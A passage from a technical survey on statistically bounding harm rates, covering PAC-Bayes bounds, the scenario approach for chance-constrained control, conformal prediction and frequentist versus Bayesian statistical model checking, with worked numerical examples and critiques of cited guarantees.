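Even though the developer need not believe the prior, a useful bound requires the prior to have put enough weight on good policies. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value any posterior can achieve depends only on how the observed error rate is distributed under the prior. For Catoni's bound, they calculate the minimum weight required. To certify an error rate of G, the prior must give a weight of at least

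α × exp( −2G²n ) / δ

to predictors with an observed error rate of at most G/(1 − α), for every α between 0 and 1.

For example, certifying an error rate of 1.5% with 60,000 data points and δ = 0.035 requires a prior weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with an observed error rate below 1.65%. Many priors put less weight than this on such predictors. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, a predictor that guesses every label at random has a chance below 10^−50,000 of achieving such a low error rate. Even a prior that already groups the images perfectly into 20 clusters, each containing images of only one digit, and guesses only the clusters' labels puts a weight of only about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ on predictors this accurate.

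The requirement on the prior can be much stricter in the running example. Suppose the developer wants Maurer's form to give a bound of 0.001 from 10,000 trials, using only policies with clean records. The divergence can then be at most 10.0 − 8.3 = 1.7, so these policies must have had at least 18% of the prior's weight before the first trial. With 100,000 trials, the required weight drops below 10⁻³⁹.

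Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have obtained useful bounds for deep networks from a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks. They credit this success more to the idea of compression than to PAC-Bayes theory, which does not explain why compressible networks should perform well on real data.

### Certifying a single policy

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average harm rate over the posterior. If the system draws a new policy for every use, this average is the harm rate users face. But a developer will usually draw one policy and keep it, and that policy's harm rate may be higher than the average. An average of 0.0058 would allow 0.58% of the posterior to consist of policies that always cause harm. With the same average, by Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a policy with a harm rate above 0.12 is at most 5%, on top of the 5% chance that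 the bound on the average is wrong.

*Disintegrated* bounds apply to the policy actually drawn. A version that Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) discuss leads to

kl( p̂(h) ‖ p(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h. If the drawn policy has a clean record and its logarithmic ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is 50, its harm rate has a bound of 0.0058, compared with 0.12 from the averaging argument. The developer must fix the method of computing Q in advance. Drawing repeatedly and keeping the policy with the best bound would invalidate the guarantee unless the developer divided δ among the draws.

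Viallard and colleagues found this bound hard to use in training because the ratio can vary greatly from one draw to the next. They replaced the ratio with a *Rényi divergence*, which depends on the whole posterior. In a basic case, this adds ln(8/δ²)/n to the right side of the bound, or 0.0008 for 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05. The Rényi divergence is also at least as large as the ordinary divergence.

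Most developers do not draw their networks from a chosen distribution. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified network by comparing it with a *surrogate*, a simpler model that already has a good bound. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled data.

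For example, suppose a developer wants to certify a network that flags harmful requests, and a surrogate has a certified error rate of 0.0058. If the two agree on all of 10,000 fresh requests, their rate of disagreement is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The network's error rate is then at most 0.0061 with 90% confidence, and this bound doesn't require labels for the fresh requests. If the developer could label them and the network made no errors, its error rate would be at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

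### Robots in new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply these bounds to robots operating in new environments. They treat each example environment as a data point and each control policy as a predictor. The theorem then bounds the average cost that policies drawn from the posterior incur in new environments. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this is a bound on the collision rate per environment.

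Majumdar and colleagues train policies by minimising the bound itself, using stochastic gradient descent when the policy is a neural network. They tested the method on simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping tasks, and on a real Parrot Swing drone flying through different arrangements of obstacles.

The sample size n is the number of environments, however long the robot spends in each. With 100 environments, no collisions, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, Maurer's form gives a bound of 0.10. A clean test on 28 held-back environments would give the same bound. However, withholding 28 of 100 environments from training could do much more harm than withholding 514 of 10,000 scenarios, so the case for PAC-Bayes is stronger here. The bound also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the examples.

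*Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an agent that faces a continuing series of tasks. Its algorithm, EPIC, maintains a distribution over policies and updates it after every N tasks. EPIC also gradually moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the prior reflects earlier experience. In simulated control problems with 1,000 or 2,000 tasks each, EPIC earned more reward than earlier methods in most cases.

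EPIC's theorem bounds the gap between expected and observed loss, where the loss is minus the total reward. It therefore limits harm only to the extent that the reward penalises harm. One of the two terms in the bound is

2H × √( N ln(2/δ) / K ),

where H is the number of steps in each task and K is the number of tasks so far. Zhang and colleagues recommend N = 25 as a starting value. After 2,000 tasks, with δ = 0.05, this term is 43% of H, the highest total reward possible if each step earns at most 1. Reducing it to 1% would take about 3.7 million tasks.

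The other term is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest positive probability that any policy distribution assigns to an event. The practical version of EPIC uses Gaussian distributions, which assign arbitrarily small probabilities to some events, so this term has no finite value. The experiments are therefore evidence that the training method works well, but the theorem gives no usable bound for the agents tested.

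## The scenario approach to chance constraints

PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are often loose because training can change so many parameters. Control engineers often have only a few numbers to choose, such as the thrusts in a short flight plan, and the scenario approach takes advantage of this. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) showed that a design that meets a requirement under enough randomly sampled conditions will violate it under only a small share of all conditions.

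### A drone near a wall

Suppose that a drone inspects a wall. Its camera works best at close range, but the drone must stay at least one metre away, and gusts push it around. In the simplest version, the engineer chooses only the planned distance x, and a gust pushes the drone w metres towards the wall. The engineer wants the smallest x for which

P( x − w < 1 ) ≤ ε.

In a fuller version, x is a list of ten sideways thrusts, one for each second of the flight, and w is the whole sequence of gusts. The engineer then has to

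minimise c(x) subject to P( f(x, w) > 0 ) ≤ ε,

where c(x) is the cost of the plan, such as its average distance from the wall, and f(x, w) is positive if the drone ever comes too close.

If the engineer knew the gusts in advance, the problem would be easy because the set of acceptable plans would be *convex*, meaning that any plan on the straight line between two acceptable plans would also be acceptable. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2019) explain that a chance constraint generally destroys this property. For example, two plans might each fail on a different 1% of gust sequences, and the plan halfway between them might fail on both sets of sequences.

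The scenario approach avoids this difficulty by sampling. The engineer draws N gust sequences, called *scenarios*, from records or a simulator, and looks for the cheapest plan that works for all of them:

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, w_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This problem is convex again, so standard software can solve it. Scenarios can also represent other kinds of uncertainty. *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, by Crespo, Slagel and Kenny of NASA (2024), tunes controllers against scenarios that may each describe a different vehicle model or operating condition.

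The zero-failure bound does not apply to a plan chosen to fit the scenarios, and a union bound cannot cover infinitely many plans. The scenario approach instead uses the fact that only a few of the scenarios determine the plan.

### Why at most d scenarios matter

In the one-variable version, the solution is one metre plus the largest sampled push, so removing any scenario other than the one with that push would leave the solution unchanged. A *support scenario* is one whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables and a unique solution has at most d support scenarios.

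This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. For each scenario, take the set of plans that work in it, and include the set of plans cheaper than the solution as one more set in the collection. No plan belongs to all these sets, so some d + 1 or fewer of them have no plan in common. One of these must be the set of cheaper plans, because the solution belongs to all the others. The others come from at most d scenarios, which together rule out every cheaper plan, so the engineer could delete the rest without changing the solution.

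The limit on support scenarios leads directly to a bound on the average harm rate. Draw N + 1 scenarios and set one aside at random. The plan based on the other N fails on it only if it is a support scenario for the full set of N + 1. At most d scenarios are, so averaged over data sets,

average harm rate ≤ d / (N + 1).

With ten decision variables and 4,764 scenarios, this average is at most 0.0021. However, an average is weak evidence about a particular data set. Using Markov's inequality alone, the engineer would need a billion scenarios to show that the harm rate is at most 0.01 with δ = 10⁻⁶.

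### The Campi–Garatti bound

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found a far stronger result. If p is the harm rate of the chosen plan, then

P( p > ε ) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i).

The bound is exact for *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support scenarios, and it holds for every other convex problem.

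The right side is the probability of fewer than d harm events in N independent trials with harm rate ε. Setting it equal to δ gives the Clopper–Pearson equation for d − 1 harm events. Each decision variable after the first therefore loosens the bound as much as one harm event would in an ordinary test. With 3,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0010 for one variable, 0.0016 for two and 0.0052 for ten.

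For d = 1, only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, which gives the zero-failure bound. In the drone example, the planned distance is too short for more than a fraction ε of gusts only if none of the N sampled gusts was among the strongest fraction ε, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

Engineers often use a simpler rule, which Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, take from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*:

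N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/δ) + d ).

The rule requires 4,764 scenarios for ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10. Solving the binomial formula numerically reduces this to about 3,260. The table shows how the number the rule requires changes with each of ε, δ and d.

| Case | Scenarios required by the rule |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶, d = 10 | 4,764 |
| δ reduced to 10⁻¹² | 7,527 |
| d increased to 100 | 22,764 |
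| ε reduced to 0.001 | 47,632 |

Reducing δ requires few extra scenarios because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so engineers commonly choose 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. But such a small δ gives little assurance that the plan is safe if there is a 1% chance that the simulator is badly wrong.

A smaller ε requires more scenarios, and each scenario adds a constraint to the problem. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single decision variable with ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, for which a standard rule requires 7,992 scenarios. The binomial formula requires only 2,995, but both figures grow in proportion to 1/ε.

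Choi and colleagues propose extrapolating from fewer scenarios. In the one-variable example, the engineer might plan for 1.5 times the largest sampled push. If pushes follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and 0.1% of them exceed a certain size, then only about two in a million exceed 1.5 times that size. If the tail is exponential, about 32 in a million do. So the method needs an assumption about pushes larger than any in the sample, which the ordinary scenario approach does not need. The extrapolation method's guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds only once ε is small enough.

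### Discarding scenarios

One freak gust can force the drone to stay much further from the wall than it usually needs to. The engineer may then prefer to discard some scenarios and accept a higher harm rate. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* shows that the solution can still have a guarantee after the engineer discards them.

If the engineer removes r scenarios, the sum in the bound runs to r + d − 1 instead of d − 1, and a factor of C(r + d − 1, r) multiplies it to account for the choice of scenarios. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes a procedure that avoids this factor for fully supported problems. The procedure removes all d support scenarios, solves the problem again, and repeats. With 4,764 scenarios, ten variables and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.0069 with no removals. Removing ten scenarios raises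 it to 0.0102 with this procedure and 0.0137 in general. The engineer must fix r before seeing the samples, and O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise an earlier verification method for choosing it afterwards.

### Wait-and-judge bounds

A problem with many decision variables may have only a few support scenarios. The *wait-and-judge* method therefore solves the problem first, counts the support scenarios, and computes a bound from that count, k. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, which presents an open-source toolbox for scenario problems, give the bound as the solution of a polynomial equation. If X is the number of harm events in N independent trials with harm rate ε, their equation is equivalent to

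N ε × P( X = k ) = δ × P( X > k ).

With 4,764 scenarios, ten decision variables and δ = 10⁻⁶, the wait-and-judge bound is 0.0047 if there are two support scenarios, compared with 0.0069 from the Campi–Garatti formula. If there are ten support scenarios, the maximum possible, the wait-and-judge bound is slightly worse, at 0.0082. The gain is much larger in problems with many variables. With 1,000 decision variables, the Campi–Garatti bound would be about 0.24, but two support scenarios would still give 0.0047.

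*Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) uses an earlier version of the theorem, which assumes that the support scenarios alone always reproduce the solution. Duplicates can break this assumption. If the strongest gust appears twice in the data, removing either copy leaves the solution unchanged, so neither counts as a support scenario. Wooding and colleagues avoid this problem for the upper bound by counting the scenarios in the smallest set that reproduces the solution.

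The method gives no sample size in advance, because k is unknown until the engineer has solved the problem. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) therefore guesses k, draws enough scenarios for that guess, and then checks the actual value of k. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) recommends wait-and-judge bounds especially when data are limited.

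The engineer could also test the plan on held-out scenarios. This usually gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes in the previous section, but it is less attractive here because the optimal plan goes as close to the wall as the sampled gusts allow, so some failures on new gusts are almost inevitable. Holding out about 2,010 of the 4,764 scenarios would match the bound of 0.0069 if the plan failed on none of them. But if the problem is fully supported, a plan based on the remaining 2,754 has an average harm rate of 10/2,755, so it would fail on about seven of the held-out scenarios on average. Seven failures would give a bound of about 0.014.

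### Non-convex problems and sample compression

The limit of d support scenarios depends on convexity. If the drone can pass a pylon on either side, or if a neural network controls it, the number of scenarios that determine the design may exceed d. *Sample compression* still gives a guarantee if the engineer can reproduce the design by running the same algorithm on only k of the N scenarios.

Each possible set of k scenarios leads to one design, and the other N − k scenarios are a fresh test of that design. If its harm rate is above ε, it passes that test with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N − k). There are C(N, k) possible sets, so the union bound gives

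P( p > ε ) ≤ C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N − k)

for a value of k fixed in advance. For k = 10, with N and δ as before, this gives a bound of 0.017, about twice the wait-and-judge figure. Wooding and colleagues describe a newer compression theory with tighter bounds. It limits the probability that a new observation would change the compressed set, and requires few assumptions.

Compression is useful only if k is much smaller than N. A neural network trained in the usual way may depend on nearly all its training data, in which case the bound gives almost no information.

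### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* uses a similar argument to decide how large a margin of error to allow around a prediction. Suppose an engineer has trained a model to predict the drone's position and then tests it on 99 new flights. The engineer sorts the 99 prediction errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next flight is exchangeable with these 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the five largest, so the probability is 5%. (Other conformal methods cover arbitrary sequences.)

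O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this is a scenario problem with one decision variable. The engineer discards the four largest errors and finds the smallest margin that covers the rest. If the engineer discards r of m errors, the average probability that the next error exceeds the margin is (r + 1)/(m + 1), which is 5/100 here. Conversely, they use conformal prediction to derive the scenario approach's average harm rate of d/(N + 1) for fully supported problems.

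The 5% is an average over both the 99 test flights and the next one, so an engineer with an unlucky set of test flights could have a margin that fails more often. Scenario theory gives the full distribution of the margin's failure rate, Beta(r + 1, m − r). In this example, the engineer can be 95% confident only that at most 9.0% of future errors will exceed the margin.

### One-step safety certificates

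Wu and colleagues use the scenario approach to certify systems whose dynamics and random disturbances are both unknown. They look for a *barrier function* h that is negative outside a safe set, non-negative inside it, and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ × h(current state),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A system that starts in the safe set and satisfies this inequality will still be in the safe set one step later.

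Their simplest method samples pairs of current and next states, then solves a linear problem for the coefficients of h. It issues a certificate only if h satisfies the inequality for every sampled pair. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the certificate guarantees that for at least 95% of states in the safe set, the system has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set for one more step. Wu and colleagues set ε = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to get this guarantee, because if more than 5% of states each had more than a 5% chance of leaving, the overall chance of leaving from a random state would exceed 0.0025.

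The method required 15,053 samples for systems with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven. A more general bound based on VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, would require about 127,000 samples for the two-variable systems. The method certified five of the nine test systems.

A simpler test would support the same one-step claim with fewer samples. If 5,520 random transitions all end in the safe set, the zero-failure bound limits the chance of leaving to 0.0025 with δ = 10⁻⁶. The barrier function also describes how transitions behave inside the safe set, but the one-step guarantee does not need that information.

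The guarantee also covers only one step, and at 95% per step, the chance of staying safe for 100 steps is about 0.6%. The 95% is measured over states drawn uniformly from the safe set. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a valid measure of the safe region wherever the system goes, and suggest applying the guarantee again at every step. But a system that tends to move towards the other 5% of states could spend most of its time there.

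### Verifying a racing drone

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) study a simulated drone that must overtake an opponent and fly through a gate without colliding. They want to know from which states the drone can rely on a policy that a neural network has learned for this task. They choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 because smaller values would require too many simulations during flight. These values lead to 158 scenarios.

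Before the race, the method simulates 158 pairs of flights from slightly different starting states and records how far apart each pair drifts. It uses the largest drift at each time step as a safety margin, and certifies a starting state if the policy succeeds with that margin to spare. By the method's theorem, a randomly sampled state has at most a 10% chance of being both certified and unsafe. This guarantee is weak when few states are certified. If a sampled state had only a 10% chance of being certified, the bound would allow every certified state to be unsafe.

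The proof also appears to use a single allowance of 0.1 for margins at about 30 time steps. If each margin were a separate decision variable, d would be 30 and the rule would require 739 scenarios. A wait-and-judge bound might need fewer, since the same pair of flights could have the largest drift at many time steps.

During the race, the method tests small regions just outside the certified one. It simulates 158 flights from random states in a region, shrinks the region if any flight fails, and repeats with new flights until all succeed. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for this whole procedure to future work, but a union bound would be enough. A region with a failure rate above 0.1 passes one round with probability less than 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even over 10,000 rounds the total probability of accepting such a region would stay below 0.001.

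In 500 simulated races, the drone succeeded more often with this method than with the alternatives Smith and colleagues tested. They note that the bounds apply to states drawn from the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone meets while racing.

### Severity, dependence and the source of scenarios

A chance constraint limits how often the drone comes too close, but not how close it comes. A gust that pushes it one centimetre past the limit counts the same as one that drives it into the wall. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the size of the worst violation for sampled convex problems and relates it to the probability of violation. An engineer who cares mainly about crashes could instead add a separate constraint on crashes with a smaller ε, which would require more scenarios.

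The Campi–Garatti bound also requires independent scenarios. If the 4,764 gust sequences came in groups of ten near-identical recordings, the bound for ten variables would rise from 0.0069 to about 0.067. The guarantee can also fail if the plan changes the gusts the drone meets, for instance by taking it closer to a corner of the building.

Scenarios represent only the source they were drawn from, even when they are independent. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) builds scenarios by storing a controller's past one-step prediction errors and drawing from them at random, separately for each future step. This method captures noise, disturbances and model errors together without assuming a distribution, and it greatly reduced constraint violations in simulations of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system.

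The scenarios are therefore independent draws from the stored errors, and the bound applies to further draws of the same kind. If the store contains 100 errors from calm weather, no scenario will contain a stronger gust than those 100 did, whether the engineer draws 4,764 scenarios or a million. Drawing each step separately also breaks up long gusts, which could push the drone further than a series of unrelated short ones. A simulator has the same limitation if its gusts are too weak or too brief.

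## Statistical model checking, frequentist and Bayesian

*Statistical model checking* uses simulation to test a finished design for a system whose behaviour is partly random, such as an engine with sensors that fail unpredictably. The engineer runs a model of the system many times, checks each run against a precisely stated property, and infers how often a run violates it. If a violation counts as a harm event, the result is an estimate of, or bound on, the harm rate of the simulated system.

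### Checking simulated runs

Engineers write the property in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, check a fuel controller for a petrol engine against the formula

¬F¹⁰⁰ G¹ ( fuel flow rate = 0 ).

G¹ means "throughout the next second", F¹⁰⁰ means "at some time in the next 100 seconds", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore requires that the fuel never stop for a whole second during those 100 seconds. Because of the time limits, a program can decide after 101 simulated seconds whether a run satisfies the formula.

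Model checkers that calculate the probability numerically can usually handle up to 10 to 100 million states, according to Zuliani and colleagues, and real control systems easily exceed that. Statistical model checking needs only a way to simulate independent runs and a probability for every choice in the model. Legay and Delahaye (2010) warn in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method fails for models that leave some choices open.

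### Fixed samples and Wald's sequential test

To estimate the harm rate to within a margin h in either direction, an engineer can fix the number of runs in advance using the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²).

For h = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval instead. It is widest when half the runs end in harm, so the sample size for that case, about 9,700 runs, is enough whatever the harm rate.

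Often the engineer only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced a test for this purpose that Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The engineer chooses a safe rate p₀ and an unsafe rate p₁ on either side of the limit. Between them lies the *indifference region*, where either answer is acceptable. After each run, the test computes

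L = P(results | p₁) / P(results | p₀).

The test accepts the system when L falls to δ/(1 − α) and rejects it when L reaches (1 − δ)/α. δ is the intended probability of accepting an unsafe system, and α is the intended probability of rejecting a safe one.

Suppose the limit is 0.001, p₀ is 0.0005, p₁ is 0.0015, and both error probabilities are 5%. The thresholds are 1/19 and 19. Each clean run multiplies L by about 0.999, and each harm event multiplies it by 3. The test accepts after 2,942 clean runs, and each harm event adds about 1,100 to that number. Three harm events in the first 350 runs lead to rejection. If the system's harm rate is 0.0005, the test needs around 6,000 runs on average, compared with about 10,500 for a fixed-size test with the same error probabilities.

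The error bound holds despite early stopping because Ville's inequality applies to 1/L when the unsafe rate is the true one. The chance that 1/L ever reaches 19 is therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3%, which is slightly above the intended 5% because Wald's thresholds are approximate. In an example from Legay and Delahaye with intended error rates of 20% and 10%, the guaranteed limits are 22.2% and 12.5%, but the error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 17.5% and 8.2%.

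The test gives no such protection inside the indifference region. A system with a harm rate of 0.0012 may often pass, even though the limit is 0.001. An engineer who wants to claim that the harm rate is at most ε should therefore set the unsafe rate p₁ to ε, rather than centering the region on ε.

### Two Bayesian stopping rules

Jha and co-authors proposed a Bayesian test in 2009. It compares how well the two sides of the limit predict the results, using the *Bayes factor*

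B = P(results | harm rate below the limit) / P(results | harm rate above it).

Each probability is an average over the part of the prior on that side. The test accepts the system when B exceeds a threshold T and rejects it when B falls below 1/T. Zuliani (2014), in *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications*, notes that Wald's test is the special case in which the prior gives equal probability to just two rates, one on each side. In that case, the Bayesian and frequentist calculations are the same.

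Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke added a method for estimating the harm rate. After each run, it updates a beta prior and places an interval of fixed width around the posterior mean, shifting the interval if needed to keep it between 0 and 1. Simulation stops when the posterior probability that the harm rate lies in this interval exceeds a chosen level, such as 99%.

### The fuel-control system

The fuel controller is an example supplied with Simulink, a simulation program. It can compensate for one failed sensor but shuts the engine down if two or more fail at the same time. Zuliani and colleagues added random one-second faults to three sensors and, starting from a uniform prior, estimated the harm rate to within 0.01 with 99% posterior probability.

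| Mean seconds between faults in the three sensors | Estimated harm rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.644 | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.147 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.016 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.0044 | 227 |

They compare these counts with 23,026 runs for a Hoeffding bound, and conclude that their method can be up to a hundred times faster. (The figure of 23,026 comes from the one-sided formula; the two-sided one requires 26,492.)

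Most of this advantage comes from avoiding Hoeffding's inequality rather than from using Bayes' rule. In the last row, judging by the estimate, all 227 runs were clean, and the reported interval is 0 to 0.02. The zero-failure confidence bound needs 228 clean runs to give the same upper limit at 99% confidence. For the first row, a fixed-sample Clopper–Pearson interval would need about 16,700 runs, only a tenth more than the Bayesian method. A frequentist doesn't know in advance that harm will be rare, but can use part of δ to get a rough estimate first and then choose the sample size, as Budde and colleagues suggest.

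*Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems* (Kim, Kim and Kim) compares frequentist and Bayesian tests on the same controller, with mean times between faults of 3, 7 and 8 seconds, and estimates a harm rate of about 0.11. The table gives the average number of runs over five repetitions, with intended errors of 1%, T = 100, and an indifference region extending 0.03 on either side of the limit.

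| Limit on the harm rate | Fixed-size test | Wald's test | Bayes-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 858, accepts | 49, accepts | 8, accepts |
| 0.3 | 1,002, accepts | 93, accepts | 26, accepts |
| 0.1 | 469, rejects | 484, rejects | 3,917, rejects four times in five |
| 0.01 | 5, rejects | 6, wrongly accepts | 27, rejects |

The Bayes-factor test was fastest when the limit was far above the harm rate and slowest when the two were close. At a limit of 0.1, the true rate probably lay inside the indifference region, where either answer was acceptable, so the frequentist tests could stop early.

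The wrong answer in the last row shows why the settings need to be checked. With a limit of 0.01 and a margin of 0.03, the safe rate p₀ would be −0.02, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to a division by zero in the formula for L. If the program used −0.02 unchanged, the first harm event would make L negative. That is below the acceptance threshold, so the harm event would cause the test to accept the system.

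### What the error theorems guarantee

Zuliani and colleagues prove that each error probability of the Bayes-factor test is at most 1/T, whatever the prior. In one of their experiments, with T = 1,000 and a limit of 0.01, the test accepted the controller after 239 runs, which is exactly the number of clean runs at which the Bayes factor first exceeds 1,000 under their prior. But a system with a harm rate just above 0.01 has a 9% chance of producing 239 clean runs, far more than the theorem's bound of 0.1%. With a limit of 0.001, the test accepts after 693 clean runs, and a system just above the limit has a 50% chance of producing them.

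The theorem is still correct, because its error probability is an average over all harm rates above the limit, weighted by the prior. Under the uniform prior, most of that weight again falls on systems that would almost never pass. Changing the prior changes the population of systems that the value 1/T applies to, but not the value itself.

Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, consider it an advantage that the Bayesian test does not assume the true rate lies outside an indifference region. In practice, the test still cannot reliably reject rates in a range just above the limit. It protects well against higher rates. In the experiment with 239 runs, a system with a harm rate of 0.03, three times the limit, would have had less than a 0.1% chance of passing. An engineer using Wald's test must state in advance the range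 it cannot reliably reject, whereas a user of the Bayes-factor test has to calculate it.

The theorem for the interval method has a more serious problem. It bounds the error by

(1 − c) π₀ / ( c (1 − π₀) ),

where c is the required posterior probability and π₀ is the prior probability of the reported interval. For c = 0.95, a margin of 0.01 and a uniform prior, π₀ is 0.02 and the bound is about 0.1%. The proof treats the interval as a hypothesis fixed in advance, but the method chooses it from the data. If harm rates really follow the prior, the reported interval is wrong in almost 5% of cases, because simulation stops as soon as the posterior probability passes 95%.

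The error can be higher still at a fixed harm rate. With the same settings, the method reports an interval from 0 to 0.02 after 148 clean runs, 235 runs with one harm event, or 312 runs with two. A system with a harm rate just above 0.02 reaches one of these results about 9.5% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval covers that rate at most 90.5% of the time. The posterior probability remains correct given the prior, but the stopping rule does not preserve frequentist coverage.

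Zuliani and colleagues point out that estimates from weak priors typically have good coverage, even in small samples. Budde and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a method *sound* only if its coverage reaches the stated level at every harm rate, not just on average. They also show that stopping once the interval is narrow enough is unsound, even if Clopper–Pearson replaces the textbook interval, because the width depends on the same results as the estimate. An engineer who wants guaranteed coverage can fix the sample size or use a confidence sequence.

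### When runs are cheap

The choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods matters less in simulation than in a clinical trial or a flight test, because more data are easy to get. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, each run took about two thirds of a second. Bounding a harm rate below 0.001 at the 95% level takes about 1,075 more failure-free runs with the zero-failure confidence bound than with Jeffreys' prior. Those extra runs would take about 12 minutes, so an engineer can choose the method that requires more data.

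Informative priors save little for the same reason. In the longest test by Zuliani and colleagues, a prior concentrated around the right answer reduced the number of runs from 1,626 to 1,463. They obtained that prior by first estimating the probability on the same model, and the 1,463 runs do not include those used for that estimate. Das and Prabhakar also found that the choice of prior had only a minor effect on verification time in their simulations of robots moving on a grid.

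Some models are much slower to simulate. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Continuous-Time Markov Chains via Sequential Bayesian Inference* (Milios, Sanguinetti and Schnoerr, 2017) avoids repeated runs by using Bayesian inference to approximate the probability directly. This is often much faster, but it replaces sampling error with an approximation error that has no confidence parameter δ.

### Rare events and importance sampling

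For very rare harms, even fast simulation takes too long. At two thirds of a second per run, showing with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take more than 60 years on one computer. If the engineer stops earlier without seeing any harm, the Bayesian bound again depends heavily on the prior.

*Importance sampling* makes harm more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose that harm occurs when two independent faults coincide, each with probability 0.001, so the harm rate is one in a million. The engineer raises both probabilities to 0.5. About a quarter of the runs now end in harm, and each of these gets the weight

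(0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004,

which is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. The average weight of harmful runs, counting zero for the others, is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million, as it should be. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will usually be within about 3.5% of the correct value. Ordinary simulation would need more than three billion runs for the same precision.

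The method can fail badly if the engineer overlooks another route to harm. Suppose a run without either fault also ends in harm with probability 0.00001. The true harm rate is then about 11 in a million. In the altered model, only a quarter of runs are free of faults, so 10,000 runs have about a 2.5% chance of including this kind of harm. The other 97.5% of the time, the engineer will report a rate of about one in a million with an error of a few per cent, although the true rate is about eleven times as high.

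A guaranteed confidence bound has to allow for such runs. In this example, a harmful run without faults would have a weight of about 4, so Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.05 to the estimate. Ten thousand clean runs of the original model would have given a bound of 0.0003. The usual intervals for importance sampling are much narrower because they estimate the variance from the observed weights and assume normally distributed error. The beta update from earlier sections does not apply, because weighted results are not yes-or-no trials. Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting the weights or mixing in runs of the original model, but they need to know how harm arises to gain much precision.

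### A different model gives a different answer

All these probabilities describe the simulated model, and they can differ greatly between simulations of the same system. For the fuel controller, with mean times between faults of 3, 7 and 8 seconds, Zuliani and colleagues estimated a harm rate of 0.64 from 24,830 runs, and Kim and colleagues estimated 0.11 from about 10,900. Both used a margin of 0.01 and a posterior probability of 99.9%. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the simulations must have differed in some way. The two groups used different versions of the software, but neither paper establishes the cause.

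The French research institute Inria also rebuilt the model from Zuliani and colleagues' description and found, with 99% confidence, a harm rate between 0.025 and 0.127. This result is hard to compare with the others because Inria's formula refers to the air-to-fuel ratio rather than fuel flow, and its description gives no fault rates. The three results don't measure how often a real engine would stop.

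### Uncertain parameters

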